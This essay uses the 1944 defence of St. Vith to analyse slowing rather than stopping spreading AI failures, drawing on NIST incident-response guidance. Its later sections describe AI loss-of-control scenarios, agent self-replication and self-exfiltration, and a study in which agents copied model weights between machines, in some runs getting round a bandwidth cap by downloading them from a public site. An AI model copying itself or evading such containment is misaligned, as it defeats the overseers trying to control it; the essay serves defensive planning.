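# Slowing a spreading AI failure instead of stopping it: the defence of St. Vith and AI incident response

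## Spreading AI failures and the difference between stopping and slowing them

Incident response is the work of finding out what is wrong when a computer system has failed or come under attack, limiting the damage, removing the cause and restoring service. Security teams have long done this against malicious software and human intruders. AI systems add a kind of failure that spreads to more installations, machines or people, sometimes without an attacker. Responders may be unable to end the harm at once, or able to do so only by accepting consequences they would rather avoid. Can they still succeed by slowing the failure down?

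Suppose a company sells an AI agent that reads and pays invoices, and 4,000 businesses use it. One morning the company sends out an update, and by noon some customers' agents are paying invoices twice. Nobody knows why. The company could switch off all 4,000 installations, which would end the double payments but also stop every legitimate payment, including those by customers whose agents work correctly. Or it could put a low limit on each payment and leave the agents running while engineers look for the fault. Some invoices would still be paid twice, but less money would be lost per hour.

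A deployment is a running installation with its own users, tools and permissions. Stopping a failure means bringing new harm to zero, for example by switching off every deployment. Slowing it means lowering the rate of new harm while some harm continues, as the payment ceiling does. Responders don't need to work out how to slow a failure if they can switch it off with little disruption, but AI failures spread in several ways, and some of them don't leave that option.

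### How an AI failure spreads

The invoice agent fails by the simplest route, a faulty model shared by many deployments. A fault in the model, or in the instructions the vendor ships with it, reaches each deployment with the update and does not spread between customers. The number of affected deployments rises as fast as the vendor's rollout and stops rising when the rollout is complete, but the harm grows for as long as the agents keep paying.

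Ordinary software can fail in a similar way. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker compromising software that a vendor then distributes to customers. Applying this example to AI models is a small inference. The paper also notes that a service provider may detect malicious activity before any single customer does, because the provider can compare events across all its customers. So when a model runs on the vendor's own computers, the vendor is often best placed to notice a fault it has distributed and withdraw it. A customer who has downloaded the model keeps the faulty copy until someone replaces it.

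Errors and instructions can also pass from one agent to another when one agent's output becomes another's input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" to mean a language model running in a loop, in which it plans a step, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats. Suppose the invoice agent sends a false payment confirmation to a supplier's ordering agent, which releases goods and changes a warehouse agent's records. The error has now spread beyond the company's product, so rolling back the update repairs the invoice agent but leaves the warehouse records wrong.

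Reid and colleagues, in a study prepared for the Australian government, sort multi-agent systems by how much common governance the agents share. One organisation may govern every agent, several organisations may share a platform with agreed rules, or the agents may meet on the open internet with no central authority. As common governance weakens, the organisation that deployed an agent holds fewer of the useful controls. Failures can then arise between agents "that no single organisation's controls can reach". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls the fast version a cascade event, meaning a feedback loop or spreading failure that moves too quickly for human oversight, although no system in it has any strategic aim. Automated trading can cause a sudden market crash in a similar way.

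Finally, an agent may spread to machines where nobody meant to install it, by copying itself or by starting new instances with credentials it has obtained. In one of Gruetzemacher's scenarios, a swarm of modestly capable agents replicates across cloud servers and consumer devices, and is hard to remove because the agents are widespread, copy themselves and adapt. Another scenario is a brief "self-exfiltration window", in which a capable system has begun to operate independently but still relies on computers that responders can identify, and has not yet built up reserves elsewhere. Slowing its spread during that window would presumably help much more than slowing it by the same amount a week later. Both are planning scenarios, so they should carry less weight than records of real events.

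A single failure can spread by more than one route, and who can stop it depends on the route. If it spreads through a shared model served by one vendor, that vendor can, in principle, withdraw the model centrally. If an error passes between agents, several organisations may have to act together to stop it, including some that have not noticed a problem. If copies run on unknown machines, nobody has a complete list of what to switch off.

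### The stages of incident response

The vocabulary for what responders do comes largely from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body. NIST's *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide*, in its second revision of August 2012, divides the work into four stages:

1. preparation;
2. detection and analysis;
3. containment, eradication and recovery;
4. post-incident activity, when the team works out what to change.

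One of the three separate jobs in the third stage is containment, which limits further damage before anyone has removed the cause. A team might shut a system down, disconnect it from the network or disable some of its functions. NIST says containment provides time to develop a remedy that fits the incident, which is also a reason to slow a failure. It also lists criteria for choosing a strategy, including the potential damage, the need to preserve evidence, the availability of the service, the time and staff the measure requires, and how long the measure lasts, from a four-hour emergency workaround to a permanent solution. Another criterion is effectiveness, with the examples "partial containment, full containment". Standard guidance has therefore included incomplete containment since 2012, although the list gives no rule for deciding when a partial measure is enough.

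Eradication removes the cause, so the failure does not return when the restrictions are lifted. Responders delete malicious software, disable breached accounts and fix the weaknesses the intruder exploited. They first have to find every affected machine, because one they miss can restart the failure. In recovery, administrators return the systems to normal operation and confirm that they work. This may involve rebuilding systems from clean backups, installing patches and changing passwords. NIST says recovery from a large incident can take months. It also says eradication is sometimes unnecessary or happens during recovery. For the invoice company, the payment ceiling is containment, replacing the agent with a corrected version is eradication, and recovery means safely lifting the ceiling and getting the duplicate payments back.

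In April 2025 Nelson and colleagues replaced the 2012 guide with a third revision, rewritten in full. They dropped most of the detailed instruction on handling incidents because, they said, such details now change too often and differ too much between organisations for one fixed document. They also replaced the four-stage cycle with the six functions of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Organisations feed back lessons from all six at any time instead of waiting for a review at the end.

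The reason given is that incidents have changed since the second revision in 2012, when they were relatively rare and narrow and a team usually finished with one in a day or two. Now they are frequent and do far more damage, and recovery often takes weeks or months. The older stages remain usable, since containment and eradication sit within Respond and organisations may keep whichever life cycle suits them. Gruetzemacher still relates AI response plans to the 2012 version.

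In the new revision, Nelson and colleagues define containment as "preventing the expansion of an incident". On a strict reading, a measure that only slows a failure does not contain it, because the failure keeps expanding. But the same entry lists preventing additional damage among containment's benefits, and a payment ceiling prevents some of that damage. On a wider reading, which fits the 2012 guide's acceptance of partial measures, stopping and slowing are both ways to contain a failure.

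### Slowing and delayed containment

Slowing a failure means acting at once to reduce the rate of harm. In delayed containment, responders who have discovered an intruder choose to watch him before they act, usually to gather evidence, and the rate of harm stays the same in the meantime. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases harm continues with the responders' knowledge, and they can claim to be buying time.

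NIST warns that delaying containment is dangerous because the attacker could gain further access or compromise other systems while the team watches. An organisation that knowingly lets a compromise continue may also be liable if the attacker uses its system against others. The guide permits watching only if the team redirects the attacker into a sandbox, an isolated environment where their actions do no damage outside, and only after the team has consulted its lawyers. In 2012 NIST classed the sandbox as a form of containment, but Nelson and colleagues treat it as a delay to containment and repeat the warning.

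The warning applies partly to slowing as well, because an intruder can do harm during the interval whatever the responders' reason for allowing it. A cap on payments, for example, doesn't prevent an intruder from stealing passwords. Slowing avoids the objection only to the extent that it limits the ways the failure could get worse, as well as the harm already visible. If the cause is a software fault with no adversary, deliberate escalation is no longer a concern, but liability may remain one. A company that knowingly leaves a faulty agent running would have to justify that decision to a customer who loses money through payments the cap allowed.

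Stopping a failure can itself cause damage. NIST describes a compromised machine on which a malicious process regularly contacts another computer. When the handler disconnects the machine, the next contact fails, and the process overwrites or encrypts the whole disk. Switching a system off also leaves the cause in place. Gruetzemacher notes that an AI system may survive in a contained state, and that lifting the restrictions too early returns everyone to roughly where they began. A complete stop can therefore prevent all new harm for a week and still need the same remedy as a partial one. Both depend on relief, meaning whatever ends the emergency if it arrives in time, such as a patch, a rollback or new credentials.

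### Area defence, mobile defence and delay

Armies have several terms for ways of holding on until relief comes. The U.S. Army's field manual FM 3-90, *Tactics* (2023), divides defensive operations into three types: area defence, mobile defence and retrograde, which is an organised movement away from the enemy. Delay is formally a variation of the retrograde, as are withdrawal and retirement. It is treated separately here because the importance of holding ground differs between area defence, mobile defence and delay.

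An area defence aims mainly to deny the enemy access to a designated piece of ground for a specific time, rather than to destroy him outright. The defender places most of his force in prepared positions that can support one another. Commanders choose this form when they have orders to keep the ground, when their troops are less mobile than the enemy's, or when they cannot spare troops for a large counterattack.

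In a mobile defence, the commander lets the attacker in. A fixing force, given only the strength it needs, shapes the enemy's advance and holds him where he is exposed. A striking force, typically half to two thirds of the defender's combat power, then destroys or defeats him. Ground matters only as far as it helps the striking force attack. The enemy may, however, overwhelm the weak fixing force or refuse to go where the defender wants him.

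The U.S. Army defines a delay as an operation in which a force under pressure "trades space for time by slowing down the enemy's momentum". The force does as much damage as it can without becoming decisively engaged, or so committed to the fight that it cannot break away. Gaining time normally takes priority over damaging the enemy.

The delaying force takes up a position from which it threatens serious resistance, so the attackers have to leave their movement formation and deploy for an assault. Before they can concentrate enough strength to win, the defenders withdraw to another position further back, where the attackers must deploy again. Repeating this requires space, and more depth behind the force ordinarily means less risk to it. Planners compare the enemy's likely rate of advance with the time their own troops need to move between positions.

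The commander must also decide whether the force should delay the enemy as long as it can while staying intact, or keep the enemy in front of a particular line until a particular time. That time is usually when another unit will have finished its work, such as preparing defences in the rear. The Army calls such a line a delay line, and the commander can tie it to an event instead of a time. Once he sets one, holding the enemy back until that time or event matters more than preserving the force, which may have to stand and fight and take heavy losses.

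Real operations mix these forms. The fixing force in a mobile defence, for instance, combines area defence with delay. In incident response, a team that puts protecting one payment ledger ahead of almost everything else is conducting something like an area defence. A team that slows a failure is conducting something like a delay, and the ground it gives up is the systems, data, money or service lost during the response. Delayed containment may look like a mobile defence, but a team that watches an intruder without preparing a counterattack has carried out only the first part of that manoeuvre, letting the enemy advance.

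### St. Vith as an analogy to be tested

In December 1944 an American force at St. Vith, in Belgium, lost the town but delayed a German offensive that depended on speed. Comparing that battle to a spreading AI failure is an analogy, not an established doctrine of incident response. The analogy supports slowing a failure only if there is a deadline after which further spread no longer achieves its aim or no longer does serious harm. Responders must also be able to slow the spread enough to matter and bear the losses in the meantime, and relief must arrive. The analogy is doubtful in places because a faulty update, unlike the German army, has no objective or timetable.

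Published plans for AI emergencies draw on other precedents. Gruetzemacher's framework covers loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For an AI system that works against its operators, the framework borrows the escalation ladder of nuclear strategy, in which each harsher step needs authority from a higher level. For accidental failures, it draws on stock-market trading halts, automatic disconnection in power grids and the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors. Such circuit breakers are meant to "slow down or decouple" the systems involved so that people can investigate and then restore them. This is close to slowing a failure, though most of the precedents are devices for a rapid halt.

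Gruetzemacher's discussion of incomplete containment comes closer to a delaying action. Gruetzemacher considers measures that hold off an irrecoverable loss of control for some time without ending the AI system's attempts to cause it. Earlier work to harden infrastructure and institutions, Gruetzemacher argues, could plausibly make this possible by removing the easiest paths to a decisive advantage. The argument is a reply to those who often dismiss the scenario as unrealistic because they think humans would stand no chance against a truly superintelligent system. It is hypothetical, and it implies that the value of the time gained depends heavily on preparation before the emergency.

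## The defence of St. Vith, 17 to 23 December 1944

On 16 December 1944 three German armies attacked through the Ardennes, a hilly forest in Belgium and Luxembourg where the American line was thin. Hitler wanted them to cross the river Meuse, seize the port of Antwerp and split the Allied armies. He expected such a defeat to make the western Allies agree to a separate peace, which would let him move troops east against the Soviet Union. Most people know the campaign as the Battle of the Bulge.

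The German plan depended on speed, because surprise and the low cloud that kept most Allied aircraft away would not last. *The Battle of St. Vith* (St. Laurent, Crow and colleagues, 1984), a study by students at the US Army's staff college, argues that the attackers had to avoid getting stuck east of the Meuse, where the hills and the weather left them little room to manoeuvre. Some German generals thought the plan too ambitious.

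### Why the Germans needed the town

St. Vith had a little over 2,000 inhabitants and lay about twelve miles behind the American front. Six paved roads met there, and a railway ran west from it. None of the main armoured thrusts was meant to go through the town, according to *The First Attacks at St. Vith* (Sons of Liberty Museum), the chapter on the opening days in Hugh Cole's official US Army history of the campaign (1965). One panzer corps would pass to the north and another to the south, each about five miles away at the nearest point. The Germans wanted St. Vith so they could finish isolating the American troops on the Schnee Eifel, a ridge to the east, protect the supply lines behind the two panzer corps, and move reinforcements between the two thrusts.

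St. Laurent and colleagues emphasize supply more. Mud and forest confined almost all vehicles to the roads, and the area's only three paved roads west started in St. Vith.

A force in the town therefore could not block the leading German tanks. By the morning of 20 December the most advanced were already 25 miles to the south-west. The defenders could only hold up the fuel, ammunition and fresh units that the tanks needed to keep going.

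### The timetable

General Walther Lucht's corps had the job of taking St. Vith. It had two infantry divisions and was part of General Hasso von Manteuffel's Fifth Panzer Army. Lucht was also due to receive Colonel Otto Remer's armoured brigade, which was built around Hitler's former headquarters guard.

| Date | What the Germans intended | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December | Manteuffel means to take St. Vith | The Germans break through around the Schnee Eifel but do not reach the town |
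| 17 December | Another account gives 18:00 as the deadline for taking it | Patrols come within two miles; the US 7th Armored Division begins to arrive |
| 18 December | Lucht's main force is still assembling | The defenders repel attacks north and east of the town |
| 19 December | Lucht receives orders to encircle St. Vith | Scattered clashes only |
| 20 December | Lucht has tentatively set his main assault for this day | Most of Remer's tanks are stuck on the roads; small attacks fail |
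| 21 December | Lucht has orders to attack with or without Remer | The Germans break the line east of the town that evening and enter it |
| 22 December | Lucht's infantry is to push on to the river Salm | Traffic in St. Vith holds up most of the corps |
| 23 December | The pursuit is to continue | The Americans withdraw across the Salm; the Germans close up to it by night |

The length of the delay depends on which dates one compares. By St. Laurent and colleagues' count, the Germans spent six days on what Manteuffel had planned to do in one. The town fell about four days after the later deadline of 18:00 on 17 December. The Germans did not control the country between St. Vith and the Salm, some fourteen miles west by road, until the night of 23 December.

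### A line built from whatever arrived

On the morning of 17 December St. Vith had almost no defenders. The 106th Infantry Division, whose headquarters was in the town, had taken over its sector less than a week before and had never been in battle. Two of its three regiments were on the Schnee Eifel, and at about 08:30 German troops met behind them at the village of Schönberg, surrounding both regiments.

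The nearest reinforcements, the 7th Armored Division, were driving more than sixty miles south from the Netherlands. Brigadier General Bruce Clarke, who led one of the division's three combat commands (brigade-sized mixtures of tanks, infantry and supporting troops), had gone ahead. In the early afternoon Major General Alan Jones of the 106th, who had no troops left to commit, put Clarke in charge of defending the town.

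Clarke's own troops had not arrived yet. The first line, about two miles east of the town, consisted mainly of engineers, some from a battalion at half strength with no recent machine-gun training. As his units came in, he sent them up the road one at a time, placing each to the left or right of those already there. *The Lucky Seventh in the Bulge* (Fontenot, 1985) quotes "No tactics applied" as Clarke's own description of that afternoon.

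The units came slowly because retreating American vehicles filled the road from the west. Brigadier General Robert Hasbrouck, the 7th Armored's commander, needed five hours to cover the last fourteen miles. One detachment of tanks and infantry got through at pistol point, threatening to run down anyone in the way. The division's artillery did not arrive until the next day. Until then, Clarke relied on an artillery battalion whose commander had stayed in position after the cavalry in front of him collapsed, and came to St. Vith looking for someone to support.

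The Germans could probably have taken the town that day. By noon their infantry was less than five miles away, with little in front of it and at least five hours of daylight left. Yet they never attacked with more than three assault guns and one or two platoons. Cole suggests that the German command did not realise how far its troops had advanced and stuck too closely to its plan, which sent the advance guard to seize a hill north-east of the town. Remer's tanks were still in reserve, and Lucht could not use them without permission from higher command.

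By midnight a rough line curved around the north and east of St. Vith. Cole calls its shape "strictly fortuitous", because Jones and Hasbrouck still intended to attack eastward in the morning and rescue the two regiments. A German advance north of the town at about 08:00 on 18 December ended that plan, and the defenders fought a delaying action instead.

### Counterattacks and moves to better ground

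That same German advance drove a thin cavalry screen out of Hünningen, barely a mile from the town. Brigadier General William Hoge, whose combat command from the 9th Armored Division was holding the south-eastern approaches, sent two tank companies and a company of tank destroyers north through St. Vith. Some of the tanks attacked the Germans' flank while the tank destroyers held them in front, and the Americans retook the position before dark. Cole counts six German tanks or assault guns destroyed, while St. Laurent and colleagues report seven tanks and an armoured car destroyed and more than a hundred infantrymen killed.

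The distances inside the curved line were short, so the defenders could use the same tanks in one sector after another. But while Hoge's companies were fighting in the north, German infantry crossed the river Our in his own sector. The cavalry troop there asked for medium tanks, and Hoge had none to send. He pulled back from the river that evening.

The counterattacks also misled the Germans about the defence's strength. On 20 December one of Lucht's divisions reported that "tanks were everywhere", and the Germans greatly overestimated the defending force in their reports that day. In his later chapter, the Sons of Liberty Museum's *St. Vith Is Lost*, Cole attributes this partly to how quickly the Americans met every probe. He also notes that Hasbrouck had put nearly all his forces into the front line, with very little in reserve. St. Laurent and colleagues say that Hasbrouck and Clarke each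 held as large a mobile reserve as he could. Both accounts can be true, since the largest reserve possible was still small.

In a pamphlet published in about 1966, the US Army's Armor School offered another explanation for German caution. On 16 December, German intelligence had placed the 7th Armored near Linnich, well to the north. When the division appeared at St. Vith a day later, German commanders may have wondered what else the Americans could move that quickly. St. Laurent and colleagues quote the pamphlet, which labels this explanation as supposition.

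The Americans gave up some ground by choice. On 19 December Clarke and Hoge agreed that Hoge's troops were badly placed, because their only way west ran through the streets of St. Vith. During the night Hoge moved them to hills behind the railway. The next afternoon one German regiment, which had not located the new line, marched towards it in close formation and took heavy losses. Another crossed the abandoned ground without opposition, reported success, and then came under American shellfire. Because of this short withdrawal, the attackers lost men and had to spend a day on new reconnaissance.

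By then the defenders were running short of supplies. The Germans had almost cut them off from their supply units on 20 December, and commanders had to make the food, water and fuel on hand last three days. For a time the gunners could fire only seven rounds per light howitzer, on the most urgent targets. An American ration dump at Gouvy, south-west of the town, helped a good deal. Its guards had set it on fire and left, but an anti-aircraft officer put out the fire and held the dump with engineers, clerks and stragglers.

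Hasbrouck sent the supply units far to the west on 18 December, partly in case the division had to retreat. Two days later he set up a small force to guard the open south-western flank, and on the night of 21 December he ordered it to hold the towns on which the southern escape road depended. Accounts of the battle often praise this early preparation of a way out, but most of Clarke's command eventually left by a forest track found later. Clarke had it scouted only on 22 December and chose it with misgivings. It could bear tanks the next morning because the ground had frozen overnight.

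### The loss of the town

By 21 December Lucht's superiors wanted St. Vith at once, so that reinforcements could use its roads. His men had dragged their guns through the traffic east of the town, and they opened fire in the early afternoon. The main infantry attack began at about 16:00, after one of the heaviest barrages Clarke's veterans had experienced. The barrage cut every means of communication except runners. The defenders threw back some of the attacks, but at 20:00 the Germans came again along the Schönberg road with infantry and heavy tanks.

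Three American tanks were waiting with their guns trained on the crest. The German tanks came over it firing flares along the ground. The flares blinded the American crews and lit up their tanks, and the Germans destroyed all three within minutes. Clarke had no reserve and could not reach the men on the ridge. At about 21:30 he ordered everyone he could still contact to form a new line on the hills west of the town.

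### The dispute over the "goose egg"

Since 20 December the troops around St. Vith had been under Major General Matthew Ridgway, whose XVIII Airborne Corps was building a front farther west. At about 02:00 on 22 December Ridgway ordered them to form a closed ring between St. Vith and the Salm, which became known as the "goose egg" from its shape on the map. St. Laurent and colleagues say that Ridgway instead ordered a withdrawal behind the river then. Cole's version, in which he ordered the ring, fits better with what followed, because the units began forming it that morning and received permission to leave it only in the afternoon.

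Ridgway wanted the ring because he was planning a counterattack to regain the line from Malmédy to St. Vith, and because he had spent the war in airborne forces, which expect to fight surrounded and receive supplies by air.

The men inside the ring thought it would be a disaster. Clarke later pointed out that it enclosed a forest with hardly any roads, so he could not have moved troops to a threatened point. He doubted that aircraft could supply such a large and scattered force, and thought it would last only two or three days without supplies. Hasbrouck made a similar case to Ridgway at the time. All his supplies had to come over one bridge near Vielsalm, German guns could fire into the position from almost any direction, and most of the roads on the map were tracks that turned to mud after two or three jeeps. If the Germans drove back the neighbouring 82nd Airborne Division by as little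 as 3,000 yards, they would cut the supply route. On learning of a new attack, he added in a postscript that unless they got out before night, "we will not have a 7th Armored Division left".

Jones was less consistent. He agreed with Hasbrouck by telephone, but then sent Ridgway a note at 12:50 saying he meant to hold the ground.

The decision fell to Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery, who had just taken command of all Allied forces north of the German breakthrough and had authority to give up ground to gather troops for a counteroffensive. That morning one of his liaison officers had asked Hasbrouck what the division should do. Hasbrouck replied that it would go on defending if the position was vital, but that he favoured withdrawal. Montgomery consulted the American army commander, Courtney Hodges, and in mid-afternoon ordered the troops out. Ridgway was the only one in the chain of command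 who disagreed.

I think Hasbrouck's answer put the issue well because it separated two questions. He could judge how long his men would last, but whether the position was still worth the losses depended on what was happening behind him, and Montgomery could judge that better.

### The withdrawal

To withdraw, Hasbrouck had to bring several thousand vehicles and men through a gap 3,000 yards wide, with two bridges, while in contact with the enemy. He had counted on darkness, but planning took at least four hours of it, and German attacks during the night pinned down the troops who were supposed to leave first. At 05:00 on 23 December he told his commanders that they would have to break away whether or not conditions were favourable.

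Hoge's troops started just after 06:00 and got away with little trouble. Clarke's followed, some across frozen fields and some along the forest track, where a single disabled tank could have trapped everyone behind it. One tank lost a tread there but rolled off into the trees. American fighter-bombers attacked the Germans near Poteau and St. Vith in clearer weather. In the river valley, the Germans caught the column of the small force on the southern flank and destroyed much of its rear, though most of the middle escaped by a side trail in the moonlight. Engineers tried to blow up the bridge at Vielsalm, but the charge failed, and they did not destroy even part of it until after midnight.

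### What it cost

The largest American loss was the two regiments on the Schnee Eifel, which surrendered on 19 and 20 December after failing to break out and never receiving a promised airdrop of supplies. St. Laurent and colleagues put the prisoners at 7,000 or more, while Cole reports a German count of nearly 8,000 by 21 December.

Whether these men should count as losses of the delaying action is debatable. The Germans had surrounded them before Clarke had any tanks in St. Vith. Jones had left them on the ridge partly because his corps commander had promised him armour by the next morning, a promise based on a bad estimate of how fast the 7th Armored could move. Cole considers the error one event in a longer sequence and doubts that it was decisive.

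Losses at the town itself were also severe. When Clarke ordered the retreat on 21 December, he had to give up as lost at least 600 officers and men still east of St. Vith, although some later made their way back through the German lines. Only about 200 of the troops who had held the eastern sector escaped, and half of those needed evacuation for wounds or exhaustion.

No published total covers exactly the force that defended St. Vith. Cole gives 3,397 killed, wounded and missing, but counts only the 7th Armored Division and a cavalry group. This omits Hoge's command, the remaining infantry regiments and many attached artillery, engineer and tank destroyer units. Nobody ever compiled losses for some of those attached units. Some accounts give 12,500 casualties out of a force of 22,000, a total so much higher that it presumably includes the two regiments that surrendered. The 88 tanks usually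 listed as lost alongside it are the 59 medium and 29 light tanks that Cole lists for the 7th Armored alone, so the two figures seem to describe different forces. Reliable figures for German losses around the town are even harder to find.

### Was it a trade of ground for time?

Clarke later described the battle as if he had given up ground deliberately. He reasoned that the real German objective lay far behind him, so he could fall back a kilometre or so a day, preserve his command and still be winning. Military instructors have long taught this version. In *Generals of the Ardennes*, Morelock titles part of the chapter on St. Vith "Leadership in a Mobile Defense", and acknowledges many hours of conversation with Clarke and access to his private files.

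This account of retiring a kilometre a day doesn't fit the positions on the ground very well. Clarke's troops held much the same ridge just east of the town from 17 to 21 December, then lost the ridge, the town and most of the men on the ridge in one evening. The description suits Hoge's sector better, since he gave ground once under pressure and once by choice. It also suits 22 December, when Clarke fell back twice in quick succession, although by then the Germans were setting the pace of the withdrawal.

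"Mobile defence" is a worse fit, at least in the sense the U.S. Army uses today, because Hasbrouck never had a large striking force. On the last afternoon his division reserve consisted of two tank destroyers. Corps had ordered him to hold St. Vith, and until the 21st his troops seem mostly to have fought an area defence with local counterattacks. The distinction matters because, if the defenders gained their time mainly by holding their positions, St. Vith is weaker evidence for planned, gradual retreat than Clarke's version suggests.

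### How much of the delay was German traffic?

Traffic caused much of the German delay at St. Vith, though nobody can separate its effect exactly from that of the American resistance. Remer's brigade was not released until late on 18 December and was still strung out along muddy roads two days later. Horse-drawn guns tangled with motor columns. So many units of the neighbouring Sixth Panzer Army strayed onto Lucht's main supply road that he set up a barrier at Schönberg and helped make arrests himself.

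The worst traffic jam came after the Germans had taken St. Vith. On 22 December units from several directions crowded into the town, some to sleep in warm houses and some to loot. Others were driving captured American vehicles that they refused to give up. Field Marshal Walter Model, who commanded all three attacking armies, had to get out of his car and walk into the town. Lucht's corps could not follow up its success in strength that day, and the Americans used the pause to organise their escape.

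The defence itself helped cause the jams, because the Germans had fewer roads to use while the Americans held the junction where so many of them met. St. Laurent and colleagues note that the 99th Infantry Division's stand farther north also helped push Sixth Panzer Army columns into Lucht's area. On 18 December one of Lucht's two divisions had to keep the trapped regiments surrounded while it attacked St. Vith, and most of its artillery was aimed at them instead of the town.

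Lucht did not manage a full-scale assault with artillery support until 21 December, and that assault broke the line within hours. The defenders had done well against smaller attacks and had helped to postpone the large one, but they had not shown that they could survive it.

### Who deserves the credit?

Clarke became the public face of the battle, partly because he lived long and talked about it often, but Hasbrouck's part was at least as large. He arrived without any order to hold St. Vith, decided that the northern flank was in danger and committed the rest of his division there. When the force was out of touch with its corps, he wrote directly to First Army headquarters, which until then had no clear picture of the battle. He persuaded the corps to cancel an order that would have taken away Hoge's troops. He also argued for the withdrawal, planned it and ran it.

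St. Laurent and colleagues say that Clarke deserves the highest praise, but complain that one admiring book about him tends to overlook the others who took part. They also stress how much depended on junior officers, who were often out of radio contact and had to decide for themselves. Fontenot credits Hasbrouck in much the same way, but he wrote a large part of the St. Laurent study as well as his own thesis, so the two works are not independent sources.

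### Manteuffel's testimony

Manteuffel, who had been trying to take the town, said in a 1965 US Army documentary that the Americans had upset the whole schedule of both his own army and the Sixth Panzer Army. This is the best-known endorsement of the defence, but he gave it twenty years later, in a film made by his former enemies. He also had an obvious reason to remember the defenders as formidable, because he had reached his objective several days late.

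Manteuffel's earlier post-war manuscripts are more mixed. According to St. Laurent and colleagues, he wrote in them that the Americans reacted faster than he expected, but also that the roads never allowed Remer's brigade to use more than a third of its strength. Cole, who had German reports written during the battle, supports him on the central point, describing an army under pressure to open the St. Vith roads so that reinforcements could keep the advance moving. Manteuffel is therefore believable when he says that the delay was real and damaging. But he is a poor guide to how much of it the defenders caused, and the Sixth Panzer Army in particular had other problems, including a leading column short of fuel and bridging equipment.

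### Defeat, delay and Bastogne

Some reference works list St. Vith as a German victory, which is correct in the sense that the Germans held the town afterwards. St. Laurent and colleagues, who admire the defenders, also say that the delay "could hardly be termed 'victory'". They and Cole judge the defence by its effect farther west, where Ridgway's corps used the time to build a front. The 82nd Airborne made contact with the St. Vith force on the evening of 20 December, and three days later the retreating troops passed through its lines. St. Laurent and colleagues think the delay was barely long enough. It is impossible to know how far the Germans would have got without it, because so many other things were going wrong for them.

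Bastogne, the road junction to the south, is much more famous. The 101st Airborne Division and other troops held it while surrounded, until George Patton's Third Army reached them. Fontenot considers the stand at St. Vith equally important and thinks Bastogne has overshadowed it. He admires the 7th Armored, but the comparison helps explain the quarrel of 22 December. The defenders of Bastogne had the road junction inside their lines, so every day they held out kept the Germans from using it. Ridgway's ring west of St. Vith would have been something like a second Bastogne, but it would have enclosed a forest when the Germans already had the junction.

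## Attackers with a deadline and failures without one

The days lost at St. Vith hurt the Germans because they were relying on surprise and bad flying weather, which would not last. An army without that deadline could have taken the town late and carried on. The value of a delay therefore depends on who is short of time, and in many AI failures that is the responders.

### Five conditions for winning by delay

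The case for slowing a failure instead of stopping it needs five things to be true:

1. The attacker must succeed by a deadline.
2. The defender can slow him past it.
3. The defender can bear the losses until then.
4. Relief arrives.
5. The defender is still able to act when it does.

If all five hold, a defender can let the attack keep moving and still defeat it. Any one can fail while the other four hold. For example, if a faulty agent has locked a company's administrators out of their accounts, a patch may arrive in time but be useless because nobody can install it.

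In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) describe a workshop where thirty experts discussed the risks of AI agents. They write that effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and procedures to follow. Agents make each of these harder to maintain. A supervisor may see only the final output when the trouble began several steps earlier, and another company may hold the logs. Responders who spend days slowing a failure have to keep all four in place throughout.

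The deadline differs from the other conditions because it depends mostly on the attacker. Skill and preparation improve a defender's chances of meeting the other conditions, but they rarely impose a deadline on an attacker who has none, and without one, delay cannot make his attack too late to succeed.

### Distance, time and slack

An attacker who must cover a distance D in a time T fails if his average speed is below D/T. An army that must advance 100 kilometres in four days has to average 25 kilometres a day. If a defender slows it to 20 kilometres a day without ever stopping it, the army will still be 20 kilometres short at the end of the fourth day.

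Because the test uses average speed, an attacker who is delayed early may still arrive on time. If he has covered a distance d by time t, he must average (D − d)/(T − t) for the rest. If the same army is held to 10 kilometres a day for the first two days, it has 80 kilometres left and must cover 40 a day. It can still arrive on time if its top speed is 50.

The defender's task is to use up the attacker's slack. At top speed v the journey takes D/v, so the attacker can lose T − D/v and still arrive on time, which here is two days. The two slow days delayed the army by only 1.6 days, because it still covered ground that would have taken 0.4 of a day at full speed. The defender can impose the delay anywhere along the route, and can give up every position, as long as the total delay is large enough. Few defenders know the numbers, though. The German timetable at St. Vith contained several dates,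 and nobody could say exactly when the cloud would lift.

The same arithmetic can apply to an AI agent. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had agents copy language models from one machine to another. The largest model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, took up about 119 gigabytes. If an agent had two hours to copy them before its session closed, it would need to average about 132 megabits per second. Capping the outgoing connection at 100 megabits per second would leave it about 29 gigabytes short.

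In some runs, however, the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of copying them from its host, which the cap would not affect. D has to be the length of the shortest route open to the attacker, which may not be the one the defender is watching. When a failure spreads by copying, D is a number of machines and most of the growth comes late, so a low average speed early on is less reassuring than it would be with an advancing army.

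### Clausewitz on unused time

The Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz opens the sixth book of *On War* (published from 1832) by arguing that holding something is easier than taking it. The defender wants to keep what he has, so he succeeds on any day when nothing changes. Clausewitz concludes that the defender "reaps where he did not sow", benefiting from any time the attacker fails to use, whether out of fear, bad judgement or laziness.

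The claim supports slowing a failure as long as the failure still has to reach something. This is because the advantage depends on which side needs the situation to change. Once a hostile system is running on a thousand machines, the responders have to remove it, while it only has to stay where it is. The system is then the defender in Clausewitz's sense, and it benefits from each day that nothing changes.

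He is also writing about unused time. A program that copies itself once a week may look idle, but it is still spreading.

### Agents whose run ends by itself

Many agents work in sessions that will end no matter what they do. The agent may reach a step limit set by the operator, its credentials may expire, or it may fill its context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once. Of all AI systems, these agents most closely resemble an attacker with a deadline, and the D/T test fits them fairly well.

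Such limits already stop agents, mostly by accident. In Air and colleagues' experiments, when an agent took over a machine but failed to copy the model to it, the cause was typically a full context window or a transfer that timed out, not a lack of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, described agents that lost track of their progress and consistently failed on longer tasks.

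This protection is weakening. By that report's figures, the length of task agents could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Air and colleagues cite a newer estimate of roughly four months. A two-hour limit that stops one model may give its successor more than enough time.

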